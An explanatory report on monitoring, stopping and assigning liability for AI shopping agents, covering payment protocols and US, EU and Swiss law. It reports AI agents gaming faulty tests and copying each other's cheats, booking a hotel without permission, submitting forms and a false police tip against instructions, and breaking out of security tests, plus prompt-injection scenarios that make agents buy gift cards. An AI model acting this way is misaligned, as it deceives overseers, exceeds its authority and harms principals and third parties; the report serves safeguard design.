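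The rates also depend on the test. In CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. The next best model was at 39% and Grok at 78%. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), coding agents with no technical barrier crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. A payment company can't use any of these figures as $\pi$ and would have to estimate it from a random sample of its own purchases. Because rates differ between models, an agent provider can change $\pi$ overnight by switching models, even if the monitor stays the same.

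### When agents copy each other

The alarm calculations so far treat each agent separately, but agents that share their work can pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but 7% of agents working alone did so.

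Other agents worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled to show whether the system had accepted it. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

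Rejecting cheats didn't stop other agents from copying them. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the record cheated too. The rejected code still showed them a way to pass the test. Vaid also built networks in which each of 256 agents saw the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

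Cheating didn't always carry over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, most of the difference disappeared. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated.

All the tasks were programming tasks with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Nobody has shown that shopping agents with a shared order history would copy an overpriced purchase because someone had approved it. If they did, comparing each agent with its peers would work badly, because the honest agent might be the unusual one.

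A monitor should therefore treat one confirmed deviation as a reason to check the other agents that saw it, even if their own scores are normal. Warnings can also help. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents copied a cheat when nobody objected, but 12 did after an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 did after a second warning. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, however, 82% still cheated after a warning, so the operator would also need to correct the record or remove the cheat from it.

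## Who sees the agent's behaviour, and how it is stopped

A monitor can assess only what appears in its log, and no log covers a whole purchase. At least five parties each hold part of the record.

### What each party sees

| Party | What it sees | What it usually can't see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Ana's instruction, the pages the agent read and its tool calls (the requests it sends to other software) | What arrived, and what other providers' agents bought | The agent |
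| Merchant | The basket, the delivery address and the agent's visits to its own site | The instruction, and the offers the agent rejected elsewhere | The order, until it ships |
| Card network | One card's payments across merchants, and one merchant's payments across cards | The items and the instruction | The payment token |
| Bank | The account's history, including payments made without the card | The items and the instruction | Any payment from the account |
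| Principal | What she asked for, what arrived and her statement | What the agent read and rejected, unless the provider shows her | The mandate |

Speakers at the November 2026 conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large US banks, discussed what banks can see when an agent makes a payment. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. A shopping task may also give the agent more access to the account than the purchase requires. The bank then sees a program with wide access making an ordinary payment, and can't tell whether anyone asked for it.

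Ilan Zerbib, founder of the startup Sapiom, asked his agent to help find a nice hotel in Tokyo. It booked three nights at a luxury property without his permission, according to Newcomer's *Early Optimism Reigns on Agentic Commerce + Personal Agents*. This would have looked like any other booking to the hotel, because only Zerbib and his agent provider had the instruction showing that he had asked only for help finding a hotel.

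### Deviations that no single party can detect

The agent provider could have caught the Tokyo booking by comparing it with the instruction. In other cases, even the provider has too little of the record to catch the problem.

Suppose a toner seller puts a false claim on its product page that misleads agents from several providers. Each provider sees a few customers buying expensive toner. The card network sees the seller's sales rise, as they might after an advertising campaign. Ana receives toner that works. To find the cause, someone would have to combine the text the agents read with the seller's sales across all cards.

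A buyer can also split the purchases for a harmful project, such as the three for a phishing campaign, between agents from different providers and cards from different banks. Each provider and bank then sees only the purchase of one cheap business service. Similarly, Ana's four agents could together overspend without any company noticing, although she could add up the four statements herself.

The goods may also differ from the order. Suppose an agent buys new cartridges and the seller ships refilled ones. The provider's log shows a correct order. Ana has the cartridges, but she may never have seen the listing that described them as new.

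### What sharing evidence would take

Luitel lists five requirements for tracing a purchase across companies: a verifiable link between the account, the agent and the task; limits specific to the task; a link between the companies' records; a check before each action; and records that show whether they have since been altered. A signed mandate can supply the first two. Linking the records is harder because a retailer may recognise the agent provider but not the particular agent, and the payment service may identify the same customer by a different label.

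Luitel suggests giving each job a random identifier, called a task reference, that is included in every request and appears in every company's records. Engineers already use similar identifiers to follow a request from one service to another. The reference gives no authority by itself, so the agent provider has to include it in the signed record of what the customer approved.

AP2 has something close to this for a single purchase. A card network could use the basket's hash to request the matching checkout mandate from the merchant or the shopping agent, but the current version does not automate this request.

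A task reference would have helped with the Tokyo hotel. It would do little about the three purchases for a phishing campaign, because each purchase was a separate job with its own reference. Luitel also wants references to be short-lived so that companies can't use them to follow people's activity. Finding a pattern across jobs requires a longer-lasting identifier, which would reduce privacy somewhat.

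Companies also need a right to see each other's records. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* advises company lawyers to check whether their contracts with agent platforms and payment processors give them the logs they would need in a dispute. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, complained in September that dispute processes don't involve all the relevant parties.

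Gordon (2026), in *‘Know your agent’*, reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa are developing a framework that would let card networks, wallets and marketplaces recognise trusted agents across their systems. Even if Ana's agent were recognised, her bank would not learn from this what she had asked it to buy. NIST is also working on agent identity, but Luitel notes that its proposed first project covers agents inside organisations and leaves out those arriving from untrusted outside sources. Ana's agent would come to the office supplier from such a source.

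### Five responses to an alarm

A party that sees something wrong can respond in several ways, listed here from mildest to most severe:

| Response | What happens to Ana's agent | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | It carries on, and Ana gets a message | A few seconds of her attention |
| Ask again | The order waits until she approves it | A delay until she answers |
| Slow down | It may place one order a day, or its payments wait before they go out | Late deliveries |
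| Suspend | It can't buy anything until someone has reviewed the alarm | All purchases stop for a while |
| Revoke | Its mandate and tokens stop working for good | Ana has to set it up again |

The choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be right. Let $p$ be that probability, $L$ the loss that a response would prevent if the alarm is true, and $C$ the cost of responding if it is false. The response is worthwhile when

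$$pL > (1-p)\,C$$

For the payment company whose monitor raised 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, $L$ has to be more than about 11 times $C$ to justify a suspension. If a wrongful suspension costs Ana $20 in delays, suspending her agent is worthwhile only if it would prevent a loss of more than $222. A $90 overpayment on toner therefore warrants a message, but suspension is justified when the agent is about to send most of her monthly budget to a new payee.

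If the merchant's software can't evaluate "recycled paper" in Ana's mandate, it can return AP2's `unresolved_constraint` error, which brings her back to approve the finished basket. The credential provider can return the same error. When the buyer is present, AP2 also lets any party challenge a payment through existing checks such as 3-D Secure, in which a bank asks the cardholder to confirm an online purchase.

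Software outside the agent should request a person's approval, rather than leaving the agent to do it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted several times anyway because it expected another confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

A suspension can be partial. Newcomer reports that Browserbase, which provides web browsers for agents, is building controls that let an agent log in to a site and browse without buying. With only purchases suspended, Ana's agent could keep comparing prices while someone reviewed its last order.

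### Do people read approval requests?

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the best measurement available, suggests that most people don't read approval requests carefully enough. The testers approved most of the dangerous commands, and refused even fewer as a session went on. A shopper may spot a strange price more easily than a strange command, but there is little reason to think that the fiftieth request would get as much attention as the first.

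A manipulated agent can also keep asking. Suppose Ana is far more careful than those testers and refuses a bad order 80% of the time. If the agent submits five such orders and her decisions are independent, the chance that she approves at least one is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

A refusal should therefore do more than stop that one order. The wallet could block that payee after the first refusal and suspend the agent after the second.

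Asking less often would also help. If Ana's agent places 50 legitimate orders a month and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, she gets one unnecessary request every two months instead of 50 a month. But if nearly all of these rare requests turn out to be harmless, she will learn to approve them too. Each request should include the reason the monitor flagged the order, for example "This seller is new, and the same cartridge costs $190 elsewhere."

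### Three ways to revoke authority

With **short expiry**, a credential lasts for perhaps an hour, and the issuer keeps renewing it until it wants to revoke it. Verifiers need no extra check, since they already read the expiry time. If the issuer decides to revoke at a random moment, the agent keeps its authority for another half hour on average and an hour at most. Shorter lifetimes reduce this delay but require more renewals. For 10,000 agents working around the clock, hourly renewal means issuing 240,000 credentials a day, and renewal every five minutes means 2.88 million.

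A **status list** is a published string of bits, one for each credential, in which 0 means valid and 1 means revoked. Each credential states its position in the list. To check a credential, the verifier downloads the list and looks up that position. A list for a million credentials takes 125 kilobytes, and because the verifier downloads all of it, the issuer doesn't learn which credential the verifier is checking. But verifiers often reuse a saved copy. If the office supplier keeps its copy for an hour, it may accept a credential for up to an hour after it is revoked.

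A **central switch** belongs to a party that every action has to pass through. Ana's wallet, for example, can stop releasing payment tokens. This immediately blocks actions that need the wallet, but no others. If the supplier lets the studio pay by invoice, the agent can still order. If the switch breaks down, either every agent's purchases stop or verifiers have to accept orders without checking. An attacker who gained control of the switch could stop all the agents that depend on it.

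| Method | Longest delay after the decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | The credential's remaining lifetime | Constant renewals |
| Status list | The age at which verifiers replace their copy | Verifiers may use an old copy or skip the check |
| Central switch | Almost none | Covers only actions that pass through it, and can fail for everyone |

The short expiry that AP2 recommends works for buying a pair of shoes, but Ana's task lasts all month. She would do better to combine a status list for the month-long mandate with payment tokens from her wallet that expire within minutes. The wallet could then cut off card payments immediately, and suppliers that accept orders on account could see from the list that the mandate had been revoked. If the agent has hired other agents, the revocation has to reach them too.

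Ana should also tell her bank that she has withdrawn the agent's permission, because pressing "stop" in the agent provider's app may not notify the bank. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a customer who gives an agent her credentials is generally responsible under US law for the payments that follow, unless the bank broke its own security procedures or knew that she had withdrawn permission.

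### How long it takes to stop an agent

The time from an agent's first bad action until nobody accepts its requests has three parts:

$$\text{time to stop} = \text{detection delay} + \text{decision delay} + \text{time for verifiers to learn}$$

Suppose Ana is moving offices and has raised her agent's monthly budget to $10,000. At 22:00 on a Friday, planted text makes the agent start buying $280 gift cards from office suppliers, one every 30 minutes. The monitor recognises the pattern after three orders and raises an alarm at 23:05. Ana is asleep and doesn't read the alert until 7:00. She revokes the mandate at 7:10, but the suppliers' copies of the status list may be up to an hour old, so some suppliers may accept orders until 8:10.

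The table shows this case and what happens if she changes parts of the system:

| System | Detection | Decision | Verifiers learn | Bad orders | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1 h 5 min | 8 h 5 min | 1 h | 21 | $5,880 |
| Alarm after the first order | 5 min | 9 h 5 min | 1 h | 21 | $5,880 |
| Wallet cuts off payments at once | 1 h 5 min | 8 h 5 min | 0 | 19 | $5,320 |
| Monitor suspends the agent automatically | 1 h 5 min | 0 | 1 h | 5 | $1,400 |
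| Monitor suspends it through the wallet | 1 h 5 min | 0 | 0 | 3 | $840 |

A faster alarm saves no money here because Ana would still sleep through it. Automatic suspension saves most of the money. It will sometimes stop a well-behaved agent overnight, but this does little harm because few office supplies are needed before morning. With Ana's original $1,000 budget, the agent could have placed only three of these orders under any of the five systems.

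### Payments that cannot be reversed

Ana loses the full amounts only if she gets nothing back. If she paid by card, she can ask for a refund or dispute the charges, so she may recover some of the money even when the agent is stopped late. An instant bank transfer or a payment in digital currency is usually much harder to recover. AP2 began with cards, but its designers plan to add digital currencies and real-time bank transfers such as India's UPI and Brazil's PIX.

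The wallet can hold such payments before sending them. If it held each one for 12 hours, Ana could cancel all 19 pending orders at 7:10 and lose no money. To catch the first bad payment in time, the hold has to last longer than the detection and decision delays combined, which came to 9 hours and 10 minutes. A 12-hour hold would also delay every genuine payment by 12 hours. Holding only payments to new payees would cause fewer delays, but it would not have protected Ana if she already used these suppliers. If a payment can't wait, the wallet should ask her before sending it.

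Some irreversible actions involve no payment at all, such as sending an email or filing a form.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. In the tip, the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, but Search Engine Journal notes that the page described no suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

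The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. By those dates, Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and nine more to report it, 81 days in total, though the police called this a "two-month delay".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this as one of several kinds of unintended action, which it says had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete its task. The Philadelphia case was different because no restriction covered ordinary forms. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal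 data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention such forms. A list of permitted actions would have been safer than a list of forbidden ones, since it would have excluded anything its writers forgot.

Only Anthropic could have detected the problem early. It had the model's transcript from the first day, while the police had one anonymous tip in a spam folder and nothing to connect it to an AI company. A spending limit would not have helped, because the form was free to submit. Binding the agent to an accountable person might have helped the police trace the tip, but only if they had looked for its source.

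A monitor that checks the agent's tool calls before they run would have shortened the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. It looks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. This model was meant to be on the internet, so the monitor would probably have missed the tip without an added rule for forms on real websites. Ordinary code could enforce a simple version of that rule by blocking every form submission that a person hasn't approved.

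Even a weekly scan of old transcripts, if it could detect the tip, would have found it within seven days. If reporting it had still taken nine days, the police would have known within 16 days instead of 81.

Anthropic's earlier security incidents also took much longer to detect than to act on. The first incidents, in which models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, date from April. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By then, evidence of the first incidents had been in its own logs for at least 84 days. The review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search that put the number at four.

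After finding the false tip, Anthropic ended the testing process that had produced it and added another validation step for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. None of these changes addresses the nine-day delay between finding the tip and telling the police. Shortening that delay would require a deadline for reporting incidents and a named person responsible for meeting it.

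## Who answers for the loss when an agent goes wrong

Stopping an agent prevents further losses but doesn't settle who pays for past ones. In law, a person is accountable for a loss if a court, a regulation or a contract can make that person bear it. The recourse condition of binding requires only that someone can reach Ana, and doesn't determine whether she has to pay.

Suppose Ana's agent has a limit of $300 per order but buys toner for $450. A signed mandate can prove that the agent broke the limit, but it can't settle who pays, because Ana has a separate relationship with each company involved. The supplier can keep the money if the order binds her. Her bank can charge her if payment law treats the payment as hers. She may also have a claim against the agent provider because the agent exceeded her limit, so she could owe the bank the full $450 and recover it from the provider.

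### The $450 order under US payment rules

Regulation E covers electronic payments, including debit card payments, from accounts that people hold mainly for personal or household purposes. It doesn't protect the studio's business account, so we'll assume for now that Ana paid from her personal account.

If a thief had made the payment, eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* would limit her loss to $50 if she told her bank within two business days of learning that her card or code was lost or stolen, and to $500 if she took longer. She could lose more only if she left an unauthorised payment on her statement unreported for over 60 days.

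These caps apply only to unauthorised transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or code. If that person exceeds what the consumer allowed, the consumer is fully liable, unless she had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission. Ana would therefore lose $50 if a thief placed a $450 order, but the full $450 if her own agent placed it.

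Regulation E defines a "person" as a human or an organisation, so software doesn't count. That probably doesn't help Ana, because if the agent is only a tool, either she made the payment herself or the agent provider made it with access she had supplied. Prompt injection is harder to classify. A transfer counts as unauthorised if someone obtained the consumer's card or code by fraud, but an attacker who plants text on a web page gets Ana's own agent to use the card or code without ever obtaining either.

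*The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the US law firm FBT Gibbons, says Regulation E has a gap. In its example, an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The customer gave the agent access, so the payment probably counts as authorised, and she loses the dispute rights she would have had if a thief had made it.

Regulation Z's limits on liability for unauthorised credit card use also protect business cardholders, as the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* confirms, so they apply to the studio's card. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, and nothing if someone without authority orders online using only the card's details. A company with ten or more employee cards can agree to accept more liability, but Ana's studio is too small for that.

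The protection also doesn't cover charges made by someone the cardholder has allowed to use the card. Use is unauthorised only if the person had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and a cardholder is liable when someone she trusted with the card exceeds her instructions. An issuer that investigates her complaint may compare the order with her past purchases and check where the goods went. Ana's agent buys the sort of thing the studio always buys and sends it to the studio, so the results of both checks would count against her.

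Consumers have a second protection under Regulation Z. If a merchant won't resolve a complaint, the cardholder can raise it with the card issuer and withhold what she still owes for the goods. In most cases the purchase must have cost more than $50 and taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. The studio can't use this protection because it isn't a consumer. Even a consumer would need a valid complaint against the merchant, and a supplier that delivered exactly the toner the agent ordered may have done nothing wrong.

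Mondaq notes that consumers can also dispute goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and that the merchant usually bears the loss. A customer who simply dislikes the agent's choice therefore has a reason to describe the purchase as a failed delivery.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form, is the main law for transfers from the studio's bank account. New York's version is in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*. A bank can charge the studio for a payment that the studio authorised or that agency law binds it to. It can also charge the studio for a payment, "whether or not authorized", that passed a commercially reasonable security procedure the two had agreed on. To do so, the bank must prove that it acted in good faith, followed the procedure and obeyed any recorded instruction from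 the studio about which payments to refuse.

It therefore matters whom Ana told about her limit. If only the agent provider knows about the $300 limit, a bank that followed a reasonable security procedure can charge the studio $450. If she gave the bank the limit in writing early enough for it to act, the bank can't rely on that procedure and would have to show that the studio authorised the payment or that agency law binds the studio to it.

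Courts decide whether a procedure is reasonable partly by the size, type and frequency of the customer's usual payments. A procedure that suits three payments a month might not suit an agent that sends 50 in a night. But if the studio turns down a reasonable procedure, chooses a weaker one and agrees in writing to be bound by it, the weaker one counts as reasonable.

| How the agent paid | Rule | Who bears the $450, as between customer and bank | What would change the result |
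|---|---|---|---|
| From Ana's personal account | Regulation E | Ana | She had already told the bank that the agent's permission was over |
| With the studio's credit card | Regulation Z | The studio | The studio had already told the card issuer the same |
| From the studio's bank account | Article 4A | The studio, if the payment passed the agreed procedure | The bank had a written $300 limit and ignored it |

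None of these rules covers Ana's claim against the agent provider. Mondaq considers this the more serious uncertainty because courts would have to decide each case on what the customer said, what the agent understood and what records survive.

### What the card networks have added

Visa and Mastercard also set rules for banks and merchants by contract. These rules have long distinguished payments a cardholder makes from charges a merchant makes later with the cardholder's advance permission, such as a monthly subscription. FBT Gibbons points out that an agent's purchase fits neither type well. Ana isn't there when it happens, and she may never have dealt with the merchant, so she may not have given it permission in advance.

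Visa's public rules now expressly cover agents. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the new framework to 18 April 2026. According to Mondaq, an agent provider must register with Visa, verify the customer's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* quotes a clause that makes the cardholder responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Regulation Z leads to a similar result. Ana can still sue the provider for breaking their contract or exceeding her instructions.

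Visa's rules require companies to keep order confirmations for 120 days, which is enough for a dispute about one bad order. If a seller overcharged a customer for a year before she noticed, two-thirds of the confirmations might be gone. A confirmation also doesn't record why her agent chose that seller. TinyFish found no dispute code for agents' mistakes in either network's public guides.

As of April, Mastercard's public processing rules didn't mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons. Mastercard instead sets requirements for them through separate programmes. In one of these, Agent Pay for Machines, Mastercard says organisations set spending limits that software enforces. Neither the rules nor the programmes have changed who bears the loss. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* reports that no liability shift exists for agents' payments. Worldpay, a payment processor,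 thinks existing rules handle fraud reasonably well. If the agent authenticated properly and the payment token was valid, the card issuer generally carries the fraud risk.

American Express has gone furthest in offering to pay for an agent's mistakes. In April it announced cover for purchases by registered agents, to begin at some later date. Its terms, set out in *The next generation of commerce*, limit the cover to US credit cards. The agent must have sent American Express the customer's approved instruction, the purchase must have departed from that instruction, and the customer must first try to return the goods. The $450 order would qualify if the instruction included the $300 limit. An overpriced $280 cartridge probably wouldn't, because it fits the instruction "toner, up to $300".

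All of this assumes the agent pays by card. With x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, an agent can pay a website instantly in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. FBT Gibbons notes that the customer then has no right to reverse the payment. The principal's rights after a payment therefore depend on which payment method the agent chooses.

### Approving a payment before anyone knows what it is

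The European rules start from what the payer knew. Under strong customer authentication, a payer must prove their identity with two independent elements, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and must know the amount and the payee. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* explains why this fits agents badly. When Ana approves a standing instruction to buy supplies, she doesn't know the amount or the payee.

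The article suggests that the customer could authenticate once, when setting up the agent, and the agent could use a token from that approval for later payments. It also suggests that she could list certain merchants as trusted payees, so that payments to them need no further check. This would suit Ana's regular suppliers but not a shop her agent has just found. For regulators to accept these arrangements, they would have to meet the purpose of the rules as well as the wording. There is no specific guidance on who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

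Companies are going ahead anyway. In July, more than 30 European card issuers took part in live agent purchases from four merchants, according to TinyFish. Visa says that each payment is linked to a verified user and that user's explicit instruction, and that its passkeys support compliance with strong customer authentication. An explicit instruction to buy a particular flight would meet the awareness requirement more easily than an instruction to spend up to €500 on travel.

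Swiss lawyers are discussing the same problem as a matter of contract. One of them, Ruggle, gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to book a suitable hotel in Geneva for no more than 700 francs. People have long approved payments in advance through standing orders, which fix the amount and the payee. This customer fixes neither, and leaves the agent to choose the hotel as well as pay for it.

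Ruggle thinks such an approval can be valid if its limits are clear enough to show whether a given payment falls within them. It should at least set a maximum for each payment and for the total, a period, a category of goods and a payment method. Ruggle then separates whether the customer authorised the payment from whether the agent did its job properly. If an agent with a 500-franc limit pays 750, the payment is unauthorised, and in principle the bank can't charge it to the customer. If an agent books a fixed ticket for 440 francs when a flexible one cost 445, the payment stands, but the customer may have a claim against whoever agreed to choose the ticket.

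Under Regulation E in the United States, a consumer whose agent overspends usually has to pay the bank in full. In Switzerland, the bank may have to bear the loss instead, although contract terms and the customer's carelessness can change that. The Swiss result may also depend on whether the bank knew about the limit, which would make it similar to Article 4A. Under both laws, Ana should tell her bank directly about the $300 limit.

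### Agency law

Regulation Z and Article 4A both leave part of the question of who bears a loss to agency law, the law on people who act for others. Actual authority is the permission a principal has given an agent, as the agent reasonably understands it. It includes implied permission for whatever the task requires, such as paying for delivery. An agent has apparent authority when the principal's own conduct leads outsiders to reasonably believe that the agent has permission, even if it does not.

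Ana's agent had no actual authority to spend $450, but it may have had apparent authority, which has to come from something the principal did. If Ana introduced the agent to the supplier as the studio's buyer and paid for several $400 orders before setting the limit, the supplier could reasonably accept another large order, unless it had seen a mandate with a $300 cap. The agent's own assurance wouldn't be enough. AP2 normally hides the price cap from merchants, so a merchant could argue that it had no reason to doubt the order, though the wallet should have refused the payment first.

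Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues for applying agency law to AI. People delegate work because they can't do or supervise all of it themselves, so they can't write down every condition in advance. Kolt imagines an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling things online. That instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any website, must report back, or may hire other agents. Courts have long settled such questions for human agents.

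In an example from Mondaq, an AI agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the customer set but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The booking would comply with the mandate, but a human travel agent who made it would have failed the customer, because the ticket obviously had to be usable. Agency law could apply the same standard to the AI agent's booking.

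One objection is that software can't be an agent in the legal sense. The standard American definition, which Kolt quotes, requires both the principal and the agent to consent to the relationship, and software can't consent. Kolt also doubts that rewards, supervision and penalties, the usual ways of controlling agents, will work when nobody can interpret an agent's decisions and it makes them very quickly and on a huge scale. Treating the software as the agent could even hurt Ana, because its acts would bind her while the provider could claim to have only sold her a tool.

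Ruggle avoids this by assigning the duties to a company. Depending on the arrangement, the bank, the AI provider or the platform has taken on the job of choosing purchases and uses the software to do it. This seems the best way to extend agency law, because it gives Ana somebody to sue. She may still recover little if the provider's terms exclude most claims.

Agency law also includes a duty of loyalty, which covers losses that a spending limit can't. Suppose the seller of the $280 cartridge secretly pays Ana's agent provider $20 for each sale. A human agent who took such a payment would normally have to hand it over to the principal, even if the cartridge was good value. Ana wouldn't need to prove that a cheaper one was available. Wagman proposes similar standards for consumer agents, modelled on the disclosure and best-interest rules for brokers and financial advisers. Providers would have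 to disclose payments from merchants and let outsiders check whose interests their agents serve. In the US, the CFPB began reconsidering in August 2025 whether a company that accesses people's financial data on their behalf should owe them a duty of loyalty, according to FBT Gibbons.

### Four answers

Existing law leaves enough gaps that companies and lawmakers still have to choose who should bear these losses.

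Making the *principal* pay is a simple rule. Ana chose the agent, set its limits and enjoys the benefits. Merchants and banks could rely on the agent's orders without studying her conversations with it, and she would have a reason to keep its limits tight. The rule works badly for prompt injection, because Ana can do little to prevent it.

The *agent provider* can see both the instruction and the pages the agent read, improve the model, and spread the cost of rare mistakes across all its customers. But some mistakes start with the customer. If Ana has two new printers and asks for toner for "the new printer", the provider can't know which she means unless the agent asks. A provider that paid for every such mistake would have to charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones, or have its agents ask so many questions that they saved little time. Dishonest customers would also have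 a reason to give vague instructions and complain later.

One argument for making the *merchant* pay is that it can take back unopened toner and resell it, while Ana has no use for it. The merchant also writes the product page, so it should pay if the page misled the agent. Making an honest shop pay is much less fair when it shipped what the agent ordered and can't resell it. According to Mondaq, large merchants can use their contracts to pass the risk to the agent platform, while small ones usually can't. Payment processors may also penalise or drop a merchant with too many disputes.

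Wagman suggests assigning the loss to *whoever could have prevented it most cheaply*. Suppose that one order in 200 is for the wrong cartridge, which costs $280 and can't go back. The expected loss is $1.40 per order. These invented figures compare three ways of reducing it:

| Who acts | Precaution | Cost per order | Mistakes prevented | Net saving per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Checks each order herself | $1.00 | 50% | −$0.30 |
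| Agent provider | Compares the cartridge with her past orders | $0.02 | 80% | $1.10 |
| Merchant | Asks for the printer model at checkout | $0.05 | 90% | $1.21 |

The provider's precaution costs the least, but the merchant's saves the most, so a rule based only on cost would pick the wrong party. With these numbers, the merchant should bear the loss if it didn't ask for the model. But nobody knows the real numbers, and working them out after each dispute would cost far more than $280, so the approach needs fixed rules for common types of mistake. It also gives little guidance when the loss comes from a new kind of attack that no one could have prevented cheaply.

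### The chip-card precedent

Wagman cites the card industry, which set such a rule when it introduced chip cards. The party that hadn't adopted the technology bore certain losses from counterfeit cards. If a bank had issued a chip card but the shop could read only magnetic stripes, the shop's side paid for the fraud. Shops therefore had a strong reason to buy new terminals.

A similar rule could cover orders that break a recorded limit. If the agent provider sent no mandate with the $450 order, the provider would pay. If it sent one with a $300 cap and the wallet released the money anyway, the wallet company would pay. This would spare Ana the loss she bears under the US rules and give each company a reason to install the checks. The evidence would also be simple, because the test is whether a valid mandate arrived, just as the test for a terminal was whether it could read chips.

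The comparison fails when an agent makes a bad choice within its limit. The card rule covered fraud with copied cards, and chips made cards hard to copy. Checking a mandate doesn't stop an agent from buying the wrong $280 cartridge or booking Wagman's holiday on the wrong weekend. Even if every company had adopted every protocol, someone would still have to bear the loss. The agent provider is usually the best party to bear it, because it has the evidence and can change the model. The principal should bear losses from instructions that a careful human assistant would also have misunderstood.

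The chip rule also came from an organization with power over the banks and shops it affected. AI companies, payment networks and commerce platforms are all writing standards for agents, and Wagman doubts they will agree on liability because each would prefer someone else to pay. The customers who now bear many of these losses have little say in those standards.

### When nobody asked for the act

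All four answers assume that somebody gave the agent a task and that it did the task badly, but a California lawsuit against OpenAI concerns agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026, when they were supposed to stay isolated during one of OpenAI's security tests. The state sued on 16 November and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026), alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

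The allegation is unproven, but it shows that whether the agents were authorised to act matters little in such a case. OpenAI both provided and ran the agents, so there was no customer to blame. It could not escape responsibility just by showing it never told them to attack anyone, because a company can be liable for carelessness with something it operates. A signed link from each agent to OpenAI would only confirm who ran the test, which is already known. Whether OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in depends on what its staff knew about the agents' earlier behaviour and what they had done to contain it.

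## Design choices to settle before agents are deployed

California's case against OpenAI depends on what the company did before its agents broke into another company's systems. Shops, banks and regulators now face a similar question about what to do in advance, because some decisions about agents will be hard to change once millions of people rely on the agents.

### The argument for building early

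The case for putting binding, spending limits and monitoring in place early rests on three claims:

1. Habits and interfaces harden, so people who start with a weak way of connecting agents keep using it.
2. Controls that arrive later leave unbound agents in use.
3. Verifiers need a common format for checking agents, which is easier to agree on before every company has built its own.

The evidence that habits become hard to change comes mainly from practitioners. *Back to the Future*, a post by two staff members at NIST, the US standards institute, reports that people commonly give agents their own passwords, although security professionals have always warned against sharing them. Developers also still give agents long-lived keys, a practice behind many serious breaches. The post draws on public comments and talks with industry, and doesn't measure how many people would switch if they had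 something better. Some habits do change late, but shops replaced their card terminals only once they had to bear fraud losses.

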